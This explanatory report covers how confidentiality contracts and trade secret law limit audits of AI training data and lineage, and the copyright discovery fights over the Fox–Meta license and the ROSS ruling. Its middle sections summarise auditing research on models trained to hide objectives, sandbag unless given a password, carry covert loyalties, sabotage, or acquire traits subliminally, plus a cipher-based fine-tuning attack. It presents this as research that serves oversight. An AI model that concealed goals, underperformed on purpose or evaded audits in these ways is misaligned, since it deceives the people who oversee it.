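# How confidentiality contracts between AI developers limit outside audits of training data and model lineage

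## Training records, confidentiality contracts and who wants to inspect them

Developers train AI models largely on material that other people made, including web pages, books, code and images. They also license archives from publishers, buy datasets from vendors, start from other companies' models, and use such models to generate training text. A model's training provenance is the record of where its training data came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. Its model lineage is the chain of earlier models the developer built it from. A publisher may want these records to find out whether a developer copied its articles, and a safety researcher may want them to check whether the training data contained questions from a safety test.

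Companies share much of this material under confidentiality clauses, which are contractual promises not to disclose specified information. Such a clause can be part of a larger contract or stand alone as a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Developers and data vendors also ask some data labelers to sign NDAs. These promises can keep outsiders from seeing the records, as can a developer's own preference for secrecy, and it is hard to tell from outside which reason applies.

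### An invented model and its four contracts

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, sells a model called Heron that answers questions about business news. To make Heron, Larkfield paid another developer for a base model, which is a trained model used as the starting point for further training, and for the right to sell what it built from it. A commercial model license covers that purchase. Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, publishes one for its predictive models of biological cells that gives customers certain rights to use the technology in their own products and services. A license of this type may require the buyer to credit the base model or not to disclose it, and an outsider cannot tell which without reading the license.

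Larkfield then trained the base model on a newspaper group's archive, under a data license. The public often knows little about such deals beyond their existence. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, an online list, marks the terms of the Associated Press's deal with Google and Axios's deal with OpenAI as undisclosed. An auditor who has read one license also cannot assume that the next resembles it. In *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing*, Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim (2022) studied efforts to standardise these contracts and expected individually negotiated ones to persist even as standard terms spread.

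Next came transcripts of earnings calls, supplied by a data vendor. Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022) is a real example of a contract for this step, and the company publishes it for all its clients. The form is public, but it leaves the description of the data, which an auditor would want, to an attached exhibit. Larkfield's vendor may also have suppliers of its own. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) distinguishes the people who produce data from the firms that aggregate, process and sell it. Larkfield has a contract only with the firm that sold it the data.

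Finally, Larkfield trained Heron on 200,000 sample questions and answers generated by a partner company's model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it makes the partner's model part of Heron's lineage even though Larkfield never held a copy. Companies that work together like this may sign a joint development agreement, which divides the rights in the results and usually includes confidentiality terms. When a developer only buys synthetic data, or software for making it, an ordinary vendor contract is enough. Syntho, a synthetic data company, publishes one with an article that defines confidential information. Larkfield may not know what its partner's model was trained on, because the partner has made confidentiality promises to its own suppliers.

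Heron therefore depends on four contracts, each with a different company. Even if Larkfield wanted to show an auditor every file, it could not waive its suppliers' rights.

### The records a provenance audit would ask for

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | What may restrict it in Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inventory | Which datasets went into training and how large each was | The data licenses, if the deals themselves are confidential |
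| Licenses | Permitted uses, duration, price | The newspaper's and the vendor's confidentiality terms |
| Acquisition logs | When and how each file arrived: purchase, download or crawl | The vendor's license; for pages that Larkfield crawled itself, only its own policy |
| Filtering records | What Larkfield removed and why | Mostly Larkfield's own trade secrets |
| Training-run records | Which files went into which run, and how much computation it took | For the base model's original training, the seller, who holds the records |
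| Identity of the base model and of the partner's model | Heron's lineage | The model license and the joint development agreement |

IBM has published details of the training data for its Granite models. The *IBM Transparency Report*, which contains IBM's answers to questions from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, names four companies that license data to IBM and five models that IBM used to generate synthetic data. IBM also describes eight filtering steps, including the removal of code without a permissive license and of data from websites on a blocklist of pirated or harmful sources.

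Training-run records are useful because an auditor can check them against the inventory. A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) per token (a word or piece of a word). IBM gives its Granite 3.0 8B model 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens of training data, which implies 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²), or about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. IBM estimates 5.66 × 10²³ from its processor hours, which is within about two percent. Both figures rest on IBM's own data, so the match shows only that the data are consistent. The check is also coarse. It would reveal an undeclared dataset of several trillion tokens but miss the complete archive of a newspaper, which is too small to change the total noticeably.

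An audit also depends on someone having kept the records. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, an IBM engineer describes tracking the exact documents used in training and recording most of the data the company discarded. A developer that kept no such records could not produce them even under a court order. An inspector could not easily reconstruct them by watching from outside either, because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, a dataset can be moved on a hard drive, whereas computing power needs data centers and specialised hardware.

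### The parts of a confidentiality clause

A confidentiality clause begins by defining what is confidential. A narrow definition covers only documents that a party has marked confidential. A broad one covers everything the parties exchange, the terms of the contract and sometimes the fact that a contract exists. Most definitions exclude information that is already public or that the recipient developed independently. Some contracts don't need a confidentiality clause. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template for sharing data to build openly licensed models, includes the NDA only as optional text in square brackets.

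IBM told Stanford CRFM that it pays license fees to three of its four licensors, and that its contract with the fourth, Webhose, prohibits it from revealing anything about compensation. IBM could still name Webhose as a source, so the contract concealed a commercial term but not the data's provenance. If the contract's definition of confidential information had covered the existence of the deal, IBM could not have named Webhose either.

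The *AI Training Data License Agreement* from the document vendor Ezel allows access by named affiliates, contractors and hosting providers. These recipients must accept written duties at least as protective as the licensee's own, and the licensee is responsible for what they do. An outside auditor can see material under a list like this only if the list includes auditors. The agreement is a fill-in template, so it is only weak evidence of what large companies sign.

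Even approved recipients of training data face limits on how they may use it. Under NVIDIA's published data agreement for model training, a company may use the datasets only for the stated purpose and may not share them with others. It also may not disclose any "evaluation, test or benchmarking results regarding the Datasets" without NVIDIA's written consent, although it may publish results about its own AI products. A customer whose tests found thousands of duplicated or mislabelled records in a dataset would need NVIDIA's permission to publish that finding.

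A contract's wording on permitted purposes can also be unclear about whether it allows training. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute between the legal publisher Fastcase and the AI company Alexi over a data license that allowed "internal research purposes". One of the main questions was whether those words covered training an AI model. Alexi filed its legal argument in redacted form, so the public could read only part of the dispute.

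A model can stay in use after the contracts for its training data end, so it matters how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. Parties often set a term of a few years for ordinary business information but protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. The duty commonly survives the end of the license. Larkfield could stop buying news text in 2027 and still have to keep the deal confidential while Heron is on sale.

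The last part is the compelled-disclosure exception, a standard contract term that lets a party disclose confidential information when a law, court or regulator requires it. Suppose Larkfield receives a subpoena for its newspaper license. It first checks that the demand is legally binding. It then notifies the newspaper, unless the law forbids that, so that it can object or ask a court to restrict who sees the document. Larkfield hands over the part the demand covers, and the rest stays confidential.

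A legal duty to disclose triggers the exception. A request from a university, a customer's questionnaire or an invitation to join a voluntary audit scheme doesn't create that duty, however good the reason for asking. Some clauses cover information that a regulator "requests", and others only what the law "requires", a difference that can determine whether a company may answer an informal letter. For most purposes, though, a company can be barred from showing a license to an auditor but allowed to show the same license to a court.

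### Why trade secret law encourages these clauses

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the European Union's trade secrets directive of the same year both require these steps, and a holder who doesn't take them can lose the right. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that disclosing a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it ends the holder's property right.

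A data vendor's lawyer therefore has good reason to put a confidentiality clause into every contract, whether or not anyone expects an audit. The signed clause is evidence that the vendor took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. It also tends to be broad, since covering too much does the vendor little harm and leaving something out could mean losing the secret. Many of the clauses that now hinder auditors were probably written for reasons unrelated to audits.

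Trade secret law leaves room for inspection. A holder can usually show a secret to an auditor who has signed an NDA, or to an agency that must by statute protect what it collects, without losing protection, because both owe a duty of confidence. Information also does not become a trade secret just because a company calls it one. If a newspaper has announced its deal with Larkfield, the deal's existence is no longer a secret, although the price may still qualify.

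### Who can inspect, and with what power

Once a lawsuit is under way, a court can order a company to produce detailed records that bear on the dispute, and a confidentiality contract does not normally excuse the company from complying. Courts often limit who may see the material through protective orders. *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) documents one from the lawsuits brought by book authors. But a court can act only when a plaintiff brings a claim, and that claim limits which records can be examined. A suit over Heron's news text might never require records about the earnings calls or the base model.

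A regulator with the power to compel disclosure does not have to wait for someone to sue. Its formal demand creates the legal duty that the compelled-disclosure exception requires, and it can ask about every stage of training if its statute allows. The law often requires the regulator to protect the secrets it collects, so it may know exactly what went into Heron while the public learns nothing. An agency whose powers do not cover training data can only request the information, as anyone else could.

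An auditor admitted by contract works with the developer's consent. IBM gave the audit firm Schellman direct access to its training data for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Such access can go deeper into the data than most lawsuits do, but the developer sets its scope and cannot grant more than its suppliers have allowed. If the newspaper's license allows disclosure only to affiliates and hosting companies, Larkfield needs the newspaper's agreement before it shows the archive to an auditor. The compelled-disclosure exception does not apply because nobody has compelled the disclosure. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a legal duty for developers above a certain threshold, and for data vendors, to disclose their training datasets to a third-party evaluator. The exception would then apply because the law would require the disclosure.

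A researcher with only public access can read what the developer publishes, test the model, and examine its weights (the trained parameters) if the developer has released them. The researcher has no duty of confidentiality and can publish every finding, but cannot make the developer answer questions. Released weights are of limited help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

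### How little developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what an outside researcher can find. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports and the index's researchers compiled the other six. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, partly because 55 of the indicators were new and several others had become stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, to 30% from 74% a year earlier (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

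Training data was the weakest area. Companies averaged 15% on the properties of their data, such as its size and its mix of languages, and eight of the 13 scored zero. They averaged 31% on how they acquired it. Only IBM disclosed its licensed data sources, although journalists had reported licensing deals by several other developers. Companies were more open about lineage, and seven of the 13 disclosed which models they had derived their own from. The scores describe flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. There is little sign that developers have become more open about suppliers since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, for example, has one general sentence on what its private third-party datasets contain.

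Contracts explain only some of this nondisclosure. In the index, Wan and colleagues generally awarded the point when a company stated clearly that a contract prohibited disclosure, which is how IBM earned full credit despite Webhose. OpenAI could have used the same rule, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists o3's licensed sources, compensation, synthetic data sources and total data size as "Not disclosed", without citing a contract as the reason. A contract is unlikely to explain the missing data size, since the total is hardly any one supplier's secret. The inference is weaker for licensors' names, because some contracts may forbid even mentioning the deal, and a company may not care enough about the points to cite a contract.

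Companies that explained why they withheld information mostly gave reasons other than confidentiality contracts. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google warned that details of training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where a developer will collect it. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data at all. They also recognize that a company may not have the information, and award some points if it admits this and names the party that does.

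IBM scored on all 34 indicators about the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral scored on none. Wan and colleagues take this spread as a sign that a company's own choices matter a great deal. But IBM sells to businesses that want assurance about where data came from, and IBM Research describes a policy of avoiding copyrighted content, so disclosure was less risky for IBM than for a company facing copyright suits. IBM also had only four licensors to name, and a developer with dozens of news and image licenses may have signed stricter terms.

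## Experiments on what auditors miss without training data

Training records matter to a safety auditor only if seeing them changes what the auditor finds. Researchers have studied this by planting a flaw in a model and asking people, or other AI models, to find it without telling them what it is.

Later work builds on an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. Part of the training text consisted of invented documents about errors that these graders make. Further training taught the model to conceal its objective. Four teams then investigated it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). The successful teams had the model's weights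 and its training data. The team that failed could only send prompts and read the replies, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The winners' techniques included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

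The game does not isolate the value of training data, because the teams that had the data also had the weights. Separating the two would require one team with only the data and another with only the weights. Only one team worked without either, so its failure may partly reflect skill or luck.

AuditBench gives some indirect evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools but without the training data. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than this text tool. On some models trained on invented documents, the text tool reached 86.6%, probably because the models were producing text similar to their training data. An auditor without the dataset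 can therefore sometimes extract a rough imitation of it. But for models trained on example conversations and then given the strongest training in concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Auditors with and without the dataset

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of data access. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further, on a dataset they upload. An attacker can use this service to remove the model's safeguards with data that looks harmless. Egler and colleagues prepared eight such attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, then rated the risk of each one 20 times with each set of tools.

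The table gives two measures of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of attacks caught when the auditor wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases.

| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
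| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The training dataset | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| The dataset, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |

The dataset helped because the auditor could use it to work out what to ask. In one attack, the model learned a cipher and gave harmful answers only to requests written in it. After reading three training examples, the auditor wrote a harmful request in the cipher and decoded the harmful reply. Without the dataset, it would have had no reason to try the cipher. But more access did not always help. An auditor that could both read the dataset and question the model did slightly worse than one that could only read the dataset.

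Lamerton and Roger found a similar contrast when they trained models to covertly favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Five prompting techniques detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. They then had another AI model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from the training data were. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When 3.125% was planted, one of three was. These samples are tiny, and the method probably missed many planted conversations, since a random 100 would contain about 12 at the higher share and only five got the highest rating.

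In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The rules barred the auditors from seeing the training datasets or trying to work out which public models these five came from. They classified one model correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

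Lineage information would probably have helped the auditors. One harmless model, Yew, was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that only made it look larger. The auditors had the original Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference, yet they put the chance that Yew was underperforming at 95%. Knowing where Yew came from would have shown them that it was not. The organisers banned attempts to identify the original models because auditors could then have compared each model with its original. No group had lineage information, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

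Training data can also explain a flaw that an auditor has found by other means. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. The model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They found odd behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI by prompting alone, but they could trace such behaviour to specific training examples only in Tülu 3, whose developers have released all its training data. An auditor of the commercial models could report the behaviour but would have to rely on the developer to find its cause.

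### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some problems are invisible even to an auditor who reads the whole dataset. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues took a "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal, such as owls, and had it generate number sequences. They filtered out explicit references to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student also acquired the preference, but only in experiments where it shared a base model with the teacher.

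A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. If the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, the two models' outputs on any input differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. When the student starts from the same base model, a small training step that brings its output closer to the teacher's moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the student moves toward the teacher, or at worst not away from it, even if the training text is only numbers. If the student starts from a different base model, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

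*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to skills. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student built from the same model was then trained on those answers. In the stronger version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student built from a different model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison model trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

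Researchers disagree about whether the shared base is strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because a student with different internal structures cannot connect the statistical pattern to the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions, mostly in small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison model, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two started with different parameters and saw their training data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points.

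That large gap applied to students trained on the teacher's text. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a shared base. A company that buys synthetic text normally receives only the text, so a shared base is still its main warning sign, though some risk remains even with a different base.

Suppose the partner model that wrote Heron's 200,000 questions and answers had a hidden bias toward one company's shares. An auditor could read every line and find nothing wrong. An auditor who knew that Heron and the partner's model shared a base would have reason to test the partner's model for unwanted traits and then look for the same traits in Heron. But Heron's contracts may conceal the identities of both the partner's model and the base. Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks, including a subliminal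 one, which their auditor caught least often, even with the dataset and every other tool.

Testing the partner's model might not be enough either. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar measured preferences passed on very different amounts of the preference, depending on how their own training documents had expressed it. The auditor might therefore need the partner's training data, which is covered by contracts that Larkfield never signed.

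### Whether one kind of access can replace another

Goyal and colleagues studied what an auditor can do when a developer refuses some kinds of access. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the auditor's analysis program, which represents computing power. They call the queries "data", but they did not vary access to training data.

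| Audit task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the analysis program was large enough; more access to internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect responses that the developer computed from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | With only the final prediction, AUROC stayed near 0.50 however many queries the auditor made; full access to internals added about 0.19 |
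| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | One layer of internal activity added 0.13 to AUROC; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

If two combinations of resources give the same accuracy, an auditor can trade one for the other. In the lie detection task, 3,000 transcripts without internal access gave an AUROC of 0.90, nearly as high as the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate such trade-offs, so that a company unwilling to expose its model's internals might offer more queries instead. These trade-offs may not hold outside the test. Even with full access and the most transcripts, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the analysis program had not trained on.

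Goyal and colleagues mention training data as a resource that others could add to the framework. For questions about a model's behaviour, other resources may partly substitute for that data. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, the standard set of harmful requests achieved much of what the dataset did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a subliminally acquired trait without the training data, by examining how training changed the student's parameters. But the method also requires the base model, so the auditor must already know the lineage. Access to the data may not be enough either. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts what unintended behaviour a dataset will cause, but it requires internal activations that closed models do not expose.

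Access to a model cannot replace records of how the developer obtained its data. Suppose Larkfield could have trained Heron on a licensed copy of the newspaper archive or on an identical pirated copy. If everything else about the training were the same, the two resulting models would be identical, so neither querying the model nor inspecting its weights could reveal which copy Larkfield had used. An auditor would need the license and the acquisition logs. Model access can be more informative about lineage, because a model can carry traces of its base model that outsiders can sometimes detect.

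A developer that cannot show an auditor its supplier's contract could therefore offer more queries or deeper access to the model instead. That might make up for the missing contract in a safety test, but it would do little to help a publisher find out how the developer got its articles.

### From planted flaws to commercial models

Most of these experiments used flaws that researchers had added through a short, narrow round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such flaws may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

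The datasets were also small enough to search. Lamerton and Roger's main training set had 60,237 conversations, whereas IBM trained its Granite 3.0 8B model on 12 trillion tokens. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a commercial dataset contained a billion documents, an auditor would have to read about four million at random to expect to find one of those 250. Access to a full commercial dataset might therefore help less than Egler and colleagues' figures suggest, unless the auditor had good tools for searching it.

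Anthropic has run a test closer to commercial practice, using the audit it performs before releasing its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. However, the three models had not been trained to conceal their behavior, and the test used Anthropic's own methods rather than an outside evaluator's.

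None of these researchers tested an auditor who had most of a dataset but not all of it, a situation that confidentiality contracts could easily produce. Larkfield, for example, might hand over its web pages but withhold the newspaper archive, and the auditor would not know whether the missing files mattered. The researchers also imposed the secrecy themselves, so their results don't show how often a contract, rather than the developer's own preference, keeps training data from the auditors of commercial models.

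## Copyright lawsuits: the Fox–Meta license and the Midjourney training data

The researchers in those experiments decided what an auditor could see, but in a lawsuit the judge decides, and can order a company to produce licenses and datasets that its contracts make confidential. Two California disputes from the autumn of 2026 show the extent of this power. In one, Fox Corporation asked a court to stop authors and publishers from seeing the license under which it supplies training content to Meta. In the other, a court approved a plan for Midjourney, which makes an image generator, to give film studios a complete copy of its image and video training data.

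### How discovery works and who sees the documents

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand evidence from the other through a process called discovery. A party can request documents, inspect data, send written questions (interrogatories) and examine witnesses under oath. It can also subpoena companies that aren't parties to the lawsuit. The federal rules allow a party to obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, as a lawyer's advice is. Commercial secrets aren't privileged, so a company that wants to withhold a confidential license must argue that the license is irrelevant or too burdensome to produce, or ask the judge for a protective order.

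That protection usually takes the form of a protective order, which the party seeking it has to justify. In a case against the US government, the Southern District of New York (2026) refused to stop the plaintiffs from republishing recordings they had obtained in discovery. No existing order covered the recordings, so any party could release them. To avoid that risk with training data, companies tend to negotiate a protective order before handing over anything sensitive.

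Most such orders have at least two tiers. Employees of the opposing company can often read documents marked "confidential" if they need them for the case. Documents marked "attorneys' eyes only" go to its outside lawyers and approved experts, and sometimes to a few of its in-house lawyers. In a 2024 order in *FuboTV Inc. et al v. The Walt Disney Company et al*, a dispute between the streaming service Fubo and Disney, the Southern District of New York let in-house lawyers see the top tier only if the litigation reasonably required it and they had signed an NDA. It barred those involved in commercial negotiations or competitive decisions. The other side also had to receive each lawyer's name, location and bar number at least seven days in advance. The order also covered documents from companies that, like Fox in the Meta case, were not parties to the lawsuit.

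A judge can also read a disputed document privately, or "in camera", before deciding whether the other side gets it. If the parties disagree about its relevance, the judge can check without disclosing it.

A document attached to a motion becomes part of the court record, which the public is presumed to have a right to read. A company that wants the document sealed must give the judge a specific reason. Much of what outsiders have learned about training data from these lawsuits came from court filings and rulings, but far more discovery material stayed with the lawyers.

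### The Fox–Meta license

*Kadrey v. Meta* began in 2023, when authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Other authors and publishers have since brought related cases. Fox is not a party to any of them, but it licenses multimedia content to Meta for AI training. Meta had the license, the drafts and the negotiation emails in its files, so the plaintiffs could request them.

*Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises the joint letter that Fox and the plaintiffs sent to Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson on October 7. According to Fox, the plaintiffs received redacted copies of the license, drafts and emails, as intended, but Meta also sent them unredacted copies by mistake. The plaintiffs set the unredacted copies aside but declined to destroy them. Fox then asked for a protective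 order requiring their destruction.

Fox argues that the documents are irrelevant because it supplies no books and because Hixson had ruled on September 10 that a market for licensing training content has no legal bearing on these cases. It also argues that the price is competitively sensitive. That concern is plausible, since anyone who knew what Meta paid could use the figure when negotiating with Fox or Meta, and some plaintiffs are publishers with their own content to license.

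The plaintiffs reply that these are Meta's own documents and that Meta never objected to producing them. They also argue that the price Meta paid Fox is relevant to damages, because it helps to show willfulness and to measure what Meta saved by "pirating" their works. US copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of a specific loss, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. To address Fox's concern about secrecy, the plaintiffs offered to limit the documents to attorneys' eyes only and to let the judge review them privately.

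The damages argument is harder for Fox to answer than the argument about the licensing market. Hixson's September ruling concerned fair use, the defense that allows some copying without permission, and how much a company saved by not paying is a separate question. Even so, the price of video may be a poor guide to the price of books. A license that Meta signed after downloading the books would also be weak evidence of what it knew when it downloaded them.

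Meta's mistake probably doesn't settle whether the documents get protection. The federal rule on documents produced in error requires the recipient to return, destroy or set aside privileged material, but a price isn't privileged. Fox therefore has to persuade the judge that the documents deserve protection on their merits. An attorneys'-eyes-only limit would remove much of the competitive risk but not all of it, because the outside lawyers might later advise the plaintiffs on licenses.

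The license is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what its confidentiality clause covers or whether a compelled-disclosure exception required Meta to warn Fox. According to PayAuthors' summary, Fox bases its objection on relevance and competitive harm and does not argue that its contract overrides the court's power. Fox seems to have obtained the redactions and a chance to object because the license is confidential. The court had not ruled when PayAuthors published its summary.

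### Why relevance decides access

Hixson's September 10 order came from a different request. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in three cases against Meta had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The plaintiffs wanted evidence about how well those companies' models write literary text, how the companies had tried to license books for training, and what software and settings they had used for torrenting (downloading files in pieces from many other users).

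Hixson refused all of it, and none of his reasons depended on a confidentiality contract. He found that the plaintiffs had not shown how other companies' models were relevant to Meta's fair use defense. He said their expert could test how torrent software works without OpenAI's or Anthropic's records. He rejected the licensing evidence because of a 2025 ruling by Judge Vince Chhabria, who presides over *Kadrey*.

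US courts decide whether copying is fair use by considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge Chhabria of the Northern District of California said market harm matters more than the purpose of the copying. But he rejected the argument by the writers suing Meta that its unlicensed training reduced their ability to sell training licenses, calling this and another of their arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*.

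Chhabria objected that counting lost license fees as market harm is circular. Whenever a developer trains on a novel without paying, the novelist loses the fee the developer might have paid. If that loss counted as market harm, the novelist would win on this factor every time, even when the use was otherwise fair. The counterargument is that the loss is no longer hypothetical once developers are buying such licenses, as in the Fox–Meta contract. Under Chhabria's rule, however, plaintiffs have trouble getting the contracts that would show how large this market is.

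No appeals court has reviewed the judge's rule yet. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal early, but in July 2026 he made them wait until he could send the issue to the appeals court with related cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

Relevance can also limit what developers obtain in discovery. Midjourney asked the studios suing it for documents about their own use of generative AI. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a court declined to make the studios reveal prompts that had not produced the images in their complaint. Requests can also fail on procedural grounds. Earlier in *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs missed a deadline to discuss with Meta a dispute over documents it had withheld as privileged, so the Northern District of California denied a motion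 about those documents.

### Whether the ROSS decision gives licenses more weight

On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use. The defendant, ROSS Intelligence, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright in 2,243 headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

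Licenses were important to the trial court's decision. The court found that ROSS's copying harmed both the legal research market and a market for AI training data, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. It did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its own data for training, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

On appeal, according to the law firm Baker Botts, Thomson Reuters claimed three kinds of harm: competition from a substitute product, loss of its exclusive use of its own content for AI training, and damage to a potential licensing market. ROSS replied that finding harm in a training market that Thomson Reuters had itself created would be circular, an argument close to the one that persuaded Chhabria.

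Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the Third Circuit ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. In Montgomery-Reeves's narrower summary of the holding, ROSS aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for a highly similar purpose. She calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and notes that ROSS's system was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. Mills's version would make training licenses central evidence in almost every AI copyright case. The opinion's summary supports the smaller claim that a developer has a weak fair use claim when it copies a company's material to compete with that company.

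The decision also doesn't bind the courts hearing the Meta and Midjourney cases, though Hixson and Chhabria may find its reasoning persuasive. The Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit. Many of the cases against OpenAI are pending in New York, where courts follow the Second Circuit. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), that court counted lost license fees as market harm where a licensing market existed or was likely to develop, so plaintiffs there already had a reason to ask for licenses before ROSS lost.

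Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that ROSS's case differed from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because ROSS's AI was not generative, the headnotes involved relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from. Afterwards, Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's fair use analysis should worry companies defending generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the decision's reach in other AI cases almost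 immediately.

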